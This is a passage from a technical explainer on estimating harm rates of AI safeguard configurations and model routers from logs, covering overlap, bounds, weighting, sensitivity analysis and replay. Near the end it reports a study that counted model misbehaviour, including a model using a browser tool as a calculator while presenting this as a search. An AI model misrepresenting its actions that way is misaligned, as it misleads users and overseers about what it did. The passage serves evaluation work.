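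The evidence for this rule is narrow. The simulations had two groups and a single assignment mechanism, and estimated the effect on the treated group. The rule comes mainly from one continuous outcome, which the researchers chose as a worst case. The study doesn't show that the same number per group is enough with three or more configurations, each of which has to match the whole log.

Rare harm is a bigger problem. The rule concerns balance and bias, so a sample that meets it can still be far too small to give a useful interval. The running example has one covariate, so 80 requests per configuration would satisfy the rule. About three of configuration 0's 80 requests would be sensitive, and its estimated harm rate would be 4.8% with a margin of roughly ±9 points.

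Counting confounders is also difficult in a log of free text. If a developer represents each prompt by an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that summarises its meaning, the rule taken literally would require about 46,000 to 61,000 requests per configuration. The true requirement could be lower, because neighbouring entries may carry much the same information, or higher, because interactions between entries may matter more than any single entry.

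Like the balance measures described earlier, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures balance on one covariate at a time, so it can miss an unbalanced interaction. *A tutorial comparing different covariate balancing methods* gives the common advice to try several methods and keep the one with the best balance that doesn't reduce the effective sample size too much. That comparison can miss the same imbalances, so a developer who follows the advice should measure balance on squares and interactions that might predict harm, including ones that none of the methods targeted.

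## What if a configuration was rarely used for some requests?

Every method so far needs overlap, meaning that each kind of request had some chance of going to each configuration. If that chance is tiny, a configuration's estimate depends on a handful of requests. If it is zero, collecting more logs will not show how the configuration performs on those requests.

In the running example, configuration 0 (no added safeguard) received 10% of sensitive requests. Suppose the provider cuts this share to 1%, sending the difference to the output filter, and later to zero. With 10,000 logged requests and correct models, the results for configuration 0 are:

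| Share of sensitive requests | Sensitive requests it handled | Harm rate over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 4.8 ± 1.1% |
| 1% | 20 | 4.8 ± 3.5% |
| 0% | 0 | anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8% |

In the second row, the log would need to be 9.5 times as large to bring the margin back to ±1.1. Even ±3.5 understates the uncertainty, because it is calculated as if the average of 20 yes-or-no outcomes were normally distributed. There is a 7% chance that at most one of the 20 responses does harm, in which case the whole interval would lie below the true value.

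In the third row, ordinary requests contribute 0.8 points and the log contains no evidence about the other 20% of traffic. Configuration 0 might have done harm on anywhere from none to all of those requests.

*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) calls the second case a practical violation of overlap and the third a structural one. More data can fix only the practical violation.

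### Fixed rules and extra configurations

A router that follows fixed rules produces structural violations for every request, because every propensity score is one or zero. If the log contains only requests routed this way, the worst-case bounds on the difference between any two configurations are at least 100 percentage points wide and always include zero. The analyst then can't tell from the log which of the two does less harm without adding assumptions.

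Adding configurations makes overlap harder even with random assignment. Each request's propensity scores sum to one, so with ten configurations at least one score is 10% or lower. If the router splits traffic equally, the standard error of each configuration's mean is about 1.8 times as large with ten configurations as with three. Rules and user preferences make this worse, since each added configuration may receive no requests of some kind. Li and Li point out that some treatments may suit only certain groups, so the average effect over everyone can describe a policy that nobody could carry out.

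### Reporting bounds

For configuration $a$, choose a threshold $c$ and treat requests with $e_a(X)\le c$ as if the log contained no outcomes for them. For an outcome between 0 and 1, the target mean satisfies

$$E[m_a(X)\,1\{e_a(X)>c\}]\;\le\;\mu(a)\;\le\;E[m_a(X)\,1\{e_a(X)>c\}]+P\{e_a(X)\le c\}.$$

The width of the bounds is the share of requests below the threshold. Susmann and colleagues derive bounds for the difference between two treatments, and the width of those bounds is the sum of the two treatments' shares.

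Bounds can be useful even when an ordinary estimate exists. Suppose only 1% of requests are sensitive, and configuration 0 handled one of the 100 sensitive requests in the log. Estimating the harm rate for sensitive requests from that one request would contribute about ±0.8 points to the overall margin, a width of 1.6 points. Assuming nothing about that harm rate adds a width of only 1 point. By contrast, in the second row of the table above, where sensitive requests make up 20% of traffic, the ordinary interval is much narrower than the bounds.

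Susmann and colleagues therefore compute intervals over a grid of thresholds and keep the narrowest, using a larger multiplier to allow for the search (about 2.1 instead of 1.96 for 162 combinations of settings). They replace the sharp threshold with a smooth one, which widens the bounds slightly but makes valid inference possible. The guarantee requires the errors of both the assignment and outcome models to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. It fails if the assignment model is wrong, because the model could then misidentify which requests lack overlap.

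Outside knowledge can narrow the bounds. If we assume the output filter never makes a response more harmful, configuration 0 must do harm on at least 10% of sensitive requests, which is the filter's rate on those requests. Configuration 0's overall rate is then at least 2.8%, above the filter's 2.4%. But for sensitive requests, we have assumed that the filter is no worse, rather than learned it from the logs.

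### Changing the weights or the population

Most analysts want a single estimate, and several methods can make it more stable. The table shows these methods for a case where configuration 0 received 1% of sensitive requests, configuration 1 received 30% and configuration 2 received 69%. Each entry is the value that the method would approach with unlimited data.

| Method | Configuration 0 | Configuration 1 | Configuration 2 | Population described |
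|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPW with correct models | 4.8% | 3.2% | 2.4% | All requests |
| IPW, scores below 5% raised to 5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 2.4% | None in common |
| Balancing to within 0.1 standard deviations | 4.0% | 3.2% | 2.8% | Different mixes, with 16%, 20% and 24% sensitive requests |
| Trimming requests with any score below 5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | Ordinary requests |
| Overlap weights | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.8% | A mix with 3.5% sensitive requests |

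**Truncating weights** brings back the original error. Raising the 1% score to 5% cuts the weight of configuration 0's sensitive requests from 100 to 20, and the unprotected model again looks safest. A correct outcome model would restore the estimate of 4.8%, but the analyst has to fit it to the same 20 sensitive requests. The correct margin is still ±3.5, but the usual AIPW formula would give about ±0.8. Its 95% interval would contain the true value only a third of the time.

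**Approximate balancing** is a milder option here. A tolerance of 0.1 standard deviations allows configuration 0's weighted share of sensitive requests to be 16% instead of 20%, which reduces its margin from ±3.5 to ±2.8 but adds a bias of 0.8 points. Configuration 2 handled too many sensitive requests, so its weighted share only falls to 24%, and the configurations are again compared on different mixes of requests.

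**Trimming** removes exactly the sensitive requests in this example, so it is clear which population the estimate covers. With many covariates, that population can be hard to describe. It may also be the wrong population, because a provider considering safeguards probably cares most about the discarded requests.

**Overlap weights** reduce the influence of such requests gradually. Li and Li's version for several treatments gives a request handled by configuration $a$ the weight

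$$w_a(X)=\frac{1/e_a(X)}{\sum_k 1/e_k(X)}.$$

The weights lie between zero and one. They make every configuration's requests resemble the same population, in which each request counts in proportion to $1/\sum_k\{1/e_k(X)\}$. This quantity is largest when all the scores are equal, and it is close to zero if any score is close to zero. Li and Li show that this weighting minimises the total large-sample variance of the pairwise comparisons if outcomes are equally noisy for all requests and configurations, which isn't true of harm in the running example.

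Their application compares medical spending across four racial groups. Under IPW, the 1,446 Asian respondents had an effective sample size of 10, and one person accounted for almost a third of the group's total weight. Overlap weights raised the effective sample size to 1,166. The estimated spending gap between White and Asian respondents fell from $2,402 to $1,160, but the two figures describe different populations, so the drop may not be entirely a correction of error.

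In Li and Li's simulations with three arms and weak overlap, nominal 95% confidence intervals from inverse probability weighting (IPW) covered their target 79–91% of the time, compared with 94–95% for overlap weights. The best trimming rule discarded 19–30% of the sample with three arms and more than half with six. All of these simulations used the correct assignment model.

A wrong assignment model is a bigger problem for overlap weights than for AIPW, because the propensity scores define the target population as well as the weights. Adding an outcome model can improve precision, but Li and Li note that the combined estimator is generally not doubly robust.

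The overlap population also depends on how the router assigns requests. With the original 10/30/60 split of sensitive requests, the overlap population happens to match the whole log, and configuration 0's harm rate is 4.8%. After the provider changes the split to 1/30/69, that rate falls to 1.7%, although configuration 0 is no safer than before. Results from logs with different routing rules are therefore not directly comparable.

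### A configuration with little traffic

A new safeguard might receive only 2.5% of traffic, spread across all kinds of request. Machine-learning classifiers often predict such a rare assignment badly, and some of the estimated propensity scores are far too close to zero.

Ballinari (2024), in *Calibrating Doubly-Robust Estimators with Unbalanced Treatment Assignment*, proposes fitting the assignment model on a more even sample. The analyst keeps all of the small arm's observations and a random subset of the others of about the same size, then converts the scores back. If $\gamma$ is the ratio of the small arm to the rest in the full data and $\hat p_S$ is the score from the even sample, the converted score is

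$$\hat p=\frac{\gamma\,\hat p_S}{\gamma\,\hat p_S+1-\hat p_S}.$$

For an arm with 5% of the data, a score of 50% in the even sample becomes 5%. Ballinari calls this conversion "calibration". The outcome models and the final average still use the full data, so the method estimates the average over everyone.

These are the root mean squared errors from a simulation with 4,000 observations and a true effect of 1:

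| Share treated | Ordinary cross-fitted AIPW | Scores limited to 1–99% | Normalised weights | Ballinari's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.188 | 0.145 | 0.149 | 0.129 |
| 5% | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 10% | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.062 |

The gain is substantial with 100 treated observations but nearly disappears with 200. In the 2.5% case, ordinary AIPW's intervals were too wide and had 98% coverage, while Ballinari's had 94%. He says the method generalises directly to more than two treatments, but his simulations have only two.

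It wouldn't help configuration 0 in the running example, which handles nearly half of all traffic and lacks only sensitive requests. Better scores can remove instability that the assignment model caused, but they can't supply outcomes that the log doesn't contain.

### How balance can hide an empty cell

If configuration 0 has no sensitive requests, a balancing program can't raise their weighted share to 20%, so exact balancing fails visibly. With two or more covariates, exact balancing may succeed even if configuration 0 has no requests with some combination of covariate values.

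In the earlier example, accounts were new or old and conversations were short or long, and each of the four combinations made up 25% of all requests. If one configuration handled no long conversations on new accounts but 1,000 requests in each of the other three combinations, stable balancing weights could still match the averages of both covariates exactly. They would give a weight of 1.5 to long conversations on old accounts and short conversations on new accounts, and zero to short conversations on old accounts. The effective sample size would still be high, at 2,000 out of 3,000.

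In case B, where each risk factor adds two points of harm, the estimate of 3% is correct. In case A, where harm is 9% in the missing combination and 1% everywhere else, the estimate is 1% but the true rate is 3%. The weights extrapolate as if harm were additive, and this can't be checked from the configuration's log. Bounds that assume nothing about harm in the missing combination run from 0.75% to 25.75% in case A.

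A propensity model with the same two terms can also hide the gap. If the configuration's true propensity scores are 50% in the three observed combinations and zero in the fourth, a logistic regression without a product term estimates the fourth score at 14%, which looks harmless. The analyst would have to count requests in each combination of covariates to notice the problem.

*Using Balancing Weights to Target the Treatment Effect on the Treated* (Ben-Michael and Keele, 2022) examines whether balancing weights let analysts keep their original target when overlap is poor. In its first two simulations, balancing weights were unbiased at every level of overlap, while IPW was badly biased when overlap was weak. But the outcomes were linear in the covariates, so extrapolating from matched averages was safe.

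In Ben-Michael and Keele's third simulation, balancing weights worked with moderate overlap but became biased when overlap was poorest. The untreated outcomes were linear in this simulation too, so the bias probably arose because the weights could no longer match the averages. Ben-Michael and Keele recommend switching to overlap weights when overlap is this poor. Their simulations have two arms and estimate the effect on the treated.

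### Overlap between generated texts

So far, overlap has concerned which configuration handles a request. A developer may also want to evaluate a new model that has never run in production, using only the old model's logged responses. This requires overlap between the texts that the two models generate.

The developer can weight each logged response by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. A program finds each probability by feeding the response to the model one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. Small differences compound, so if each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely under the new model, the response gets a weight of about 17,000.

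*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The logged responses came from Llama 3.3 70B. The other four configurations were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a changed system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a deliberately unhelpful version. GPT-5's scores for every response served as the ground truth, so the benchmark measures agreement with GPT-5 rather than with users.

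The raw weights were almost useless. Landesberg and Narayan then stabilised them by making them depend on a cheaper AI judge's score, rising or falling steadily with it. The effective sample size rose dramatically:

| Configuration | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, stabilised | Logged responses typical of this configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new seed | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
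| Changed prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

Importance weighting with stabilised weights had an effective sample size of 95% but ranked only 47% of pairs correctly, no better than guessing. Stabilising makes the weights more even but doesn't add any responses of the kind the new model would write. At that effective sample size, the weights typically differ from their average by only about 22%, so the estimate stays close to the old model's average.

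The last column shows target-typicality coverage, a diagnostic from Landesberg and Narayan. It is the share of logged responses whose average token probability falls within the range containing the most typical 90% of the new model's own responses. They recommend coverage of at least 70% before relying on logged text. Only the copy with a new seed passed, so the benchmark offers little evidence about exactly where the threshold should be.

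Low coverage is probably only part of the explanation. By Landesberg and Narayan's formula, it raises the minimum standard error by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.1 for the three configurations that failed, while the total factors are 24 to 61. The rest comes from differences between the two models' distributions within the typical range. The token probabilities were also unreliable, since the copy with a new seed had a raw effective sample size of 26% when it should have had 100%. Landesberg and Narayan say they can't separate the two causes.

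Their direct method doesn't use the weights. Each configuration generates new answers to the prompts, and the cheap judge scores them. Those scores are then converted to the GPT-5 scale using a small sample of GPT-5 scores. The doubly robust version adds a correction based on the weighted logged responses.

| Method | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting, raw weights | 38.3% |
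| Importance weighting, stabilised weights | 47.1% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78.3% |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights, adjusted for response length | 94.1% |
| Direct, adjusted for response length | 94.4% |

The doubly robust estimator did no better than the direct one because the logged responses added mostly noise. Both figures might look worse without the deliberately bad configuration, which is in four of the ten pairs. The direct estimator's intervals contained the average GPT-5 score about 95% of the time when a bootstrap refitted the score conversion and the estimate included a correction from the sample that GPT-5 scored.

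These objections don't apply to AIPW on a log where every configuration handled requests, because AIPW then uses each configuration's own outcomes and doesn't substitute one model's text for another's. It also works when the outcome is what the user did next, which a rerun can't supply.

### When the prompt is a covariate

Including more of the prompt's text in the propensity model makes unconfoundedness more believable, because the text may contain whatever influenced both the assignment and the outcome. But it also makes the assignment easier to predict, which pushes the fitted propensity scores towards zero and one.

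In *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, Zhang and Cai (2025) used intensive-care records to estimate how giving patients intravenous fluids affected readmission. With 42 structured variables, 8% of patients had fitted propensity scores below 3% or above 97%. Adding the doctors' notes raised that share to 20%.

Some of those extreme scores may be artefacts. Notes contain many words that are unrelated to the outcome, and a flexible model can use them to separate the treatment groups even when the true probabilities are moderate. Zhang and Cai's method keeps a small set of words. It penalises any remaining dependence between errors in predicting treatment and errors in predicting the outcome, because such dependence suggests that the selected words leave out a confounder.

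They tested it on real notes with simulated treatments and outcomes, where only a few infection-related words affected both.

| Text method | Scores outside 3–97% | IPW coverage | AIPW coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalBERT | 31.0% | 48.5% | 87.5% |
| Zhang and Cai's model without word selection | 29.6% | 51.0% | 89.5% |
| Zhang and Cai's full method | 10.7% | 76.0% | 90.0% |

Selecting words helped IPW a great deal. It also reduced AIPW's average absolute error from 0.32 to 0.26 but hardly changed its coverage, which stayed below the nominal 95%.

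On the real patients, the method left no extreme scores. That doesn't show that it kept the right words, because dropping anything that predicts treatment, even a confounder, improves overlap.

The same choice arises with an AI router that reads the prompt. If it sends every request containing a particular word to the output filter, adjusting for that word leaves no overlap between the filter and the other configurations for those requests. The analyst can safely leave the word out only if it doesn't help predict potential harm given the other covariates. If the word marks more dangerous requests, leaving it out restores overlap but also reintroduces confounding.

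## What if the log omits the reason for the assignment?

Suppose the provider in the running example never logged whether a request was sensitive. Its system still sends most sensitive requests to the output filter, but the analyst sees only which configuration handled each request and whether the response did harm. This is unlogged confounding, where something outside the log affects both the assignment and the outcome. A better model can correct misspecification, but it can't remove this confounding.

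Without the flag, even the best possible assignment and outcome models can't account for the kind of request, so AIPW again returns the raw averages of 1.76%, 3.2% and 6.2%. Balancing weights give the same results because there are no covariates left to balance. With 10,000 requests, configuration 0's 95% interval runs from about 1.4% to 2.1%, although its true harm rate is 4.8%. More data only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

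The mistake can't be detected from the log, because both models describe the logged data correctly and every balance check passes. *Sensitivity Analysis of Inverse Probability Weighting Estimators of Causal Effects* (Basit, Latif and Wahed, 2023) calls the assumption of no unmeasured confounding fundamentally unverifiable from observed data.

A partial record helps less than one might expect. Suppose the log contains a label from a classifier that is right about 95% of requests of each kind, while the routing still follows the true kind. Adjusting perfectly for that label gives harm rates of 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.1%, so the unprotected model still looks slightly safer than the others. Configuration 0 handled so many more ordinary requests than sensitive ones that 56% of its requests labelled "sensitive" are really ordinary, compared with 3% for the filter. If the classifier is right 80% of the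 time, the estimates are 2.0%, 3.2% and 4.9%.

### Is the logged query enough?

To train a router that picks a language model for each query, Tsiourvas and colleagues assume that past assignment was unrelated to the potential outcomes once the query's embedding is fixed. The router should maximise utility, defined as the quality of the answer minus $\lambda$ times its cost.

1. Fit an outcome model and an assignment model to the log, and limit extreme propensity scores.
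2. Compute the AIPW score of every model on every query, as an estimate of the utility that model would have had.
3. Train a neural network to minimise regret, the average gap between the best estimated utility for a query and that of the model the network picks. A hard choice gives the training algorithm no gradient to follow, so the network outputs probabilities and the training minimises the expected regret.

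A further version takes $\lambda$ as an input, so that one router can serve users with different budgets.

Their two benchmarks are RouterBench, with 11 models, and SPROUT, with 44,241 prompts and 13 models. Both contain every model's result on every prompt, and Tsiourvas and colleagues simulated a log by keeping one result per prompt. These are average utilities on SPROUT over ten simulated logs:

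| Training method | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=500$ | $\lambda=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the bias from past routing | 66.9 | 54.1 | 39.0 |
| Separate outcome model for each language model | 83.3 | 63.2 | 54.3 |
| Regression on the doubly robust scores | 83.5 | 63.6 | 54.6 |
| Regret minimisation on the doubly robust scores | 85.0 | 65.5 | 57.0 |
| Uses every model's result (upper benchmark) | 86.0 | 67.0 | 58.8 |

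Most of the gain comes from fitting a separate outcome model for each language model. Replacing those outcome models with a regression on the doubly robust scores adds at most about half a point at any cost setting, which is within the variation between trials. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how much the propensity correction helps.

The simulated log also doesn't quite satisfy the assumption behind the method. The simulation picked each model with a probability proportional to $e$ raised to that model's accuracy on the same prompt. If answers score 0 or 1, a model that gets the prompt right is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one that gets it wrong, and the embedding can't fully predict which models will get it right. The assignment therefore depends on the potential outcomes. If the models' successes were independent, a model that answers 70% of a group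 of similar prompts correctly would score about 86% in the log, and one that answers 50% correctly would score about 72%. Both figures are far too high, but the models still rank in the right order because the distortion has the same form for each of them. An unlogged cause that favours one model could do much more damage to a router.

The assumption is reasonable for an automatic router that reads only the prompt, as long as the log stores the prompt. It is much weaker when users both choose the model and judge the answer. Jin and Syrgkanis start from that case and assume that unlogged traits of the user affect both the choice and the rating. Recommender systems have a similar problem because an unknown recommendation policy often shapes the test data, as Jeunen and London (2023) explain in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*.

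### Adding an experiment and a replay

Jin and Syrgkanis combine three sources of data: a large confounded log, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a replay that runs each model on stored requests. The replay shows what each model would have written, and the experiment shows how users rate such text when they didn't choose the model.

Suppose half of all readers like short summaries and rate them 0.9 on average, while the rest rate them 0.5. In a randomised experiment, short summaries average 0.7. If 80% of the people who pick a terse model are readers who like short summaries, the same summaries average 0.82 in the log. Adjusting for the text doesn't remove this bias, because it comes from which readers chose the model.

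Let $M$ be the text a model produces, and let $r^*(x,m)$ be the average rating in the experiment of text $m$ written for request $x$. The identification theorem is

$$\mu(a)=E_X\big\{E_{M\sim \text{replay}(X,a)}[\,r^*(X,M)\,]\big\}.$$

To use it, the analyst replays each stored request through model $a$, predicts the rating that the experiment's users would give the new text, and averages the predictions. The result is correct under five assumptions:

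- Chance alone picks the model in the experiment.
- Replay produces the same distribution of texts as real use, and only texts of kinds that also occur in the experiment.
- A given user would judge a given text in the same way in the log, in the experiment and after a switch to model $a$.
- Once the request and the model are fixed, the user's unlogged traits don't affect the text.
- The experiment's requests represent the target population.

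Under their causal graph, the model also affects the rating only through its text, which excludes any effect of speed or of a brand name that users can see.

In the proof, random assignment makes the model independent of the user's traits, and the fourth assumption then makes the text independent of them too. The experiment's ratings of a given text therefore come from a representative mix of users. The third assumption lets us apply those ratings to the case where everyone uses model $a$. Replay provides the texts for that case, and the last assumption ensures the right mix of requests.

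The log does not appear in the formula and needn't satisfy unconfoundedness. In the example, more log entries would only make the estimate of 0.82 more precise. But a large log can show broad patterns, such as a dislike of invented facts, that a few hundred experimental ratings would miss. The log is used to reduce estimation error, and the experiment corrects the log's bias.

(Under the same assumptions, the experiment alone would also identify each tested model's average, simply by averaging its ratings. Replay mainly improves precision, since a rating of one model's text also helps to score similar texts by the others.)

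### No method was best everywhere

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six families of estimators on 48 news articles and 20 summarisation systems. An AI judge scored one stored summary for each article-system pair on faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four simulated types of user gave these qualities different weights. Jin and Syrgkanis created both the log and the experiment by resampling this pool under their own routing rules, so neither records real users' choices.

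The 48 settings combine six strengths of confounding, two log sizes, two experiment sizes and two definitions of the reward. The task in every setting was to recommend a system for each held-out article. Regret is the best system's reward minus the recommended system's reward.

| Method | What it takes from the log | Average rank | Regret above the best method in each setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Ratings, with a weight tuned on the experiment | 2.04 | 4.8% |
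| Log only | All its ratings | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| Experiment only | Nothing | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Corrected log | A first prediction, which the experiment corrects | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| Corrected log with pooling | A first prediction and part of the correction | 4.40 | 24.0% |
| Learned features | Only a compact description of the texts | 5.62 | 77.6% |

The log-only method did surprisingly well, but confounding could still have biased its scores, because a method that overrates every summary can still pick the right one. Which method did better also depended on the number of experimental ratings. With 2,000 log entries and the simpler reward, the log-only method had lower regret than the experiment-only method when the experiment had 20 ratings (0.0128 against 0.0170), but higher regret when it had 200 (0.0128 against 0.0121).

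On a second benchmark, of code patches, learned features did best when the reward mostly measured the size and focus of a patch, but methods that used the log's ratings did better once the reward gave more weight to whether the patch fixed the bug. Most of the gaps between the top two methods were small.

The more relevant test for comparing configurations is how accurately each method estimated the systems' average rewards. Jin and Syrgkanis compared direct estimates, which average the predicted rewards, with doubly robust ones, which add a correction based on the experiment's prediction errors. The table shows root mean squared errors on the summarisation benchmark, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over experiments with 100, 200 and 800 ratings.

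| Method | Direct | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Pooling | 0.048 | 0.054 |
| Learned features | 0.020 | 0.056 |
| Experiment only | 0.084 | 0.161 |

With 20 systems, the correction multiplies each prediction error by 20, and an experiment with 100 ratings has only about five per system, so the correction adds a lot of noise. It still helped the log-only method, because it also removed some of the confounding bias. The experiment-only method had no confounding bias to remove, and its error nearly doubled. With 800 ratings, the correction also helped the pooling method. In a separate simulation with strong self-selection and a deliberately crude reward model, the correction cut the error from 0.066 to 0.015 with 3,200 ratings.

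Learned features gave the worst recommendations for individual articles but the best estimates of average rewards, so a developer can't choose a method for one task based on its results on the other. Jin and Syrgkanis measured the size of the errors but didn't test whether confidence intervals would have contained the true values.

### How strong would the unlogged cause have to be?

An analyst with only a log can't remove the bias from an unlogged cause, but can calculate how strong that cause would have to be to overturn the ranking. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. Basit and colleagues trace the first formal sensitivity analysis to a 1959 paper by Cornfield and colleagues on smoking and lung cancer.

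Basit and colleagues extend a common version, the marginal sensitivity model, to several treatments. Let $e_a(x,y)$ be the probability that a request went to configuration $a$, given its covariates $x$ and its potential outcome $Y(a)=y$. If the log omits nothing important, this equals the ordinary propensity score $e_a(x)$. The model lets the odds differ by a factor of up to $\Lambda$:

$$\frac1\Lambda\le\frac{e_a(x,y)/\{1-e_a(x,y)\}}{e_a(x)/\{1-e_a(x)\}}\le\Lambda\qquad\text{for every configuration }a.$$

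$\Lambda=1$ means unconfoundedness. $\Lambda=2$ means that learning the potential outcome could at most double or halve the odds that the request went to that configuration. For each $\Lambda$, the analyst finds the highest and lowest target means consistent with the log.

This is easy for a rare harm and a log without covariates. If configuration $a$ handled a share $s$ of requests and did harm on a share $r$ of those, the bounds are

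$$r\left\{s+\frac{1-s}{\Lambda}\right\}\le\mu(a)\le r\{s+(1-s)\Lambda\}.$$

The log shows what happened on the configuration's own requests. On all the others, its harm rate could have been up to $\Lambda$ times higher or lower. For the running example without the sensitivity flag, and with unlimited data, the bounds are:

| $\Lambda$ | Configuration 0 | Configuration 1 | Configuration 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
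| 1 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| 1.5 | 1.5–2.2% | 2.5–4.3% | 4.5–8.7% |
| 2 | 1.3–2.6% | 2.1–5.4% | 3.7–11.2% |
| 3 | 1.2–3.5% | 1.7–7.7% | 2.9–16.1% |
| 4.5 | 1.1–4.8% | 1.5–11.0% | 2.3–23.6% |
| Truth | 4.8% | 3.2% | 2.4% |

At $\Lambda=1.5$ the raw order still holds. Safety fine-tuning could be as good as no safeguard once $\Lambda$ reaches about 1.6, and the filter could be as good as no safeguard once $\Lambda$ reaches 2.6. The routing in the example corresponds to a $\Lambda$ of about 4.5, the first value in the table at which all three ranges contain the truth. An analyst who thought $\Lambda$ couldn't exceed 2 would conclude that the unprotected model was safer than the filter.

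The hard part is judging which values are plausible. A common approach is to leave out a logged covariate, see how much the odds of assignment change, and assume that the unlogged cause is no stronger than that covariate. This assumption is risky for a safety router. If its designers built it around a danger signal that the log omits, the unlogged cause is probably stronger than anything in the log.

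Some comparisons can remain significant under much more confounding than others. Basit and colleagues analysed fish consumption and blood mercury in 1,107 Americans, grouped by whether they had eaten no fish, 1–12 servings or more than 12 servings in the past month. Assuming unconfoundedness, all three differences between groups were significant at the 90% level. The difference between the highest group and the group that ate none remained significant when allowing for confounding up to $\Lambda=4.48$. The difference between the two fish-eating groups was still significant at 2.12 but not at 2.72, and the difference between no fish and 1–12 servings was no longer significant at 1.65. A developer ranking AI configurations can likewise report a separate threshold for each pair.

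These intervals come from a bootstrap that recalculates the bounds in every draw, and they are reliable only when overlap is good. In simulations with three treatments and 750 observations, nominal 90% intervals missed the true range about 9–13% of the time with good overlap and 13–50% of the time with weak overlap, where the miss rate rose with $\Lambda$.

A wrong assignment model is still a problem here because the bounds start from its scores. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (Tan, 2022) combines the marginal sensitivity model with Tan's calibrated fits. As in his earlier method, the intervals are doubly robust if the outcome model is linear, but they need a correct assignment model if it is logistic. The bounds also use a model of the outcome's quantiles. If that model is wrong, the bounds are wider than necessary but still valid.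 Tan's theory again covers only two arms.

Other sensitivity models suit other kinds of knowledge about the log:

- *A Risk-Ratio-Based Marginal Sensitivity Model for Causal Effects in Observational Studies* (2023) limits the ratio of the probabilities themselves instead of their odds, and also covers several treatments.
- Bonvini (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Marginal Structural Models*, includes a model in which unlogged confounding affects only a fraction of the population. This could suit a service where most users keep the default configuration and a few choose their own.
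- Jun and Zincenko (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders*, assume that the unlogged cause sorts people into a limited number of types, much as the missing flag has two values. They try to recover the types from the shape of the outcome distribution. A single yes-or-no outcome has too little shape for that, because a mixture of two harm rates looks like one intermediate rate, so the method seems better suited to graded scores.

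### Recording the probabilities

If the provider's system draws the configuration at random, the provider can avoid much of this trouble by logging the probability it used for each request, even if the log omits the reason for that probability. In the running example, the log would record a probability of 0.6 or 0.1 for configuration 0, and IPW would give the correct 4.8% even if the analyst never learns why the probabilities differ.

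If the log omits the reason for the assignment, one remedy is to have the router record the probability with which it chose the configuration. This must be the probability given everything the router used, including the account's history. The remedy isn't available when fixed rules or users pick the configuration.

### Randomising a small share of traffic

In those cases, the provider can assign a small share of requests at random. If it randomised 5% of a million requests equally across the three configurations, simple averages over those 50,000 requests would give harm rates of 4.8 ± 0.3%, 3.2 ± 0.3% and 2.4 ± 0.2%, which is precise enough to rank all three. Analysing the other 950,000 requests without the flag would give a harm rate of 1.76 ± 0.04% for configuration 0. The disagreement between the two estimates would also show that the log is confounded, which no analysis of the log alone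 could show.

With only 10,000 requests, the random slice would contain about 167 per configuration, and the margin for configuration 0 would be roughly ±3 points. Small providers would need to randomise a larger share of requests or wait longer. In the million-request example, the random slice would also produce about 190 more harmful responses than normal routing, because it sends more sensitive requests to the unprotected model.

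### Replaying stored requests

Replay avoids the assignment problem because every configuration answers the same requests. If the provider in the example stored the prompts and could grade harm reliably, it could run a random sample of the prompts through all three configurations and recover the correct ranking without the flag.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested replay on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. They took the conversations up to a user's message, had a candidate model write the next response, and used an AI grader to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they compared the forecast rates with those in actual use, a direct check that few causal methods get.

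OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that replay's predictions had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several GPT-5-series releases. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases where a comparison was possible, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate on average than assuming no change from the previous model.

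Some errors were large enough to reverse a ranking. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns of GPT-5.4 using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real one. Without those differences, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

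Tools are one source of such differences, because their results depend on files and websites that change. Williams and colleagues replayed coding sessions with a model imitating the tools. When they gave that model the original session, the code as it stood at the time and other records, a separate model could no longer tell the replays from real sessions. Personal memory is another source. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) shows that a model can answer the same prompt differently in a logged-in user's session than in a system with no memory. If the replay omits the memory, the user's traits affect the real text but not the replayed text, and Jin and Syrgkanis's fourth assumption fails.

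That assumption also fails in general for conversations with several turns, because a stored conversation contains the user's reactions to the old model, and a different answer early on would have led to different questions later. Williams and colleagues regenerate only one response. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts, but they were counting misbehaviour in single responses, where this limitation matters least. It matters more if the outcome is whether a user eventually obtained dangerous instructions.

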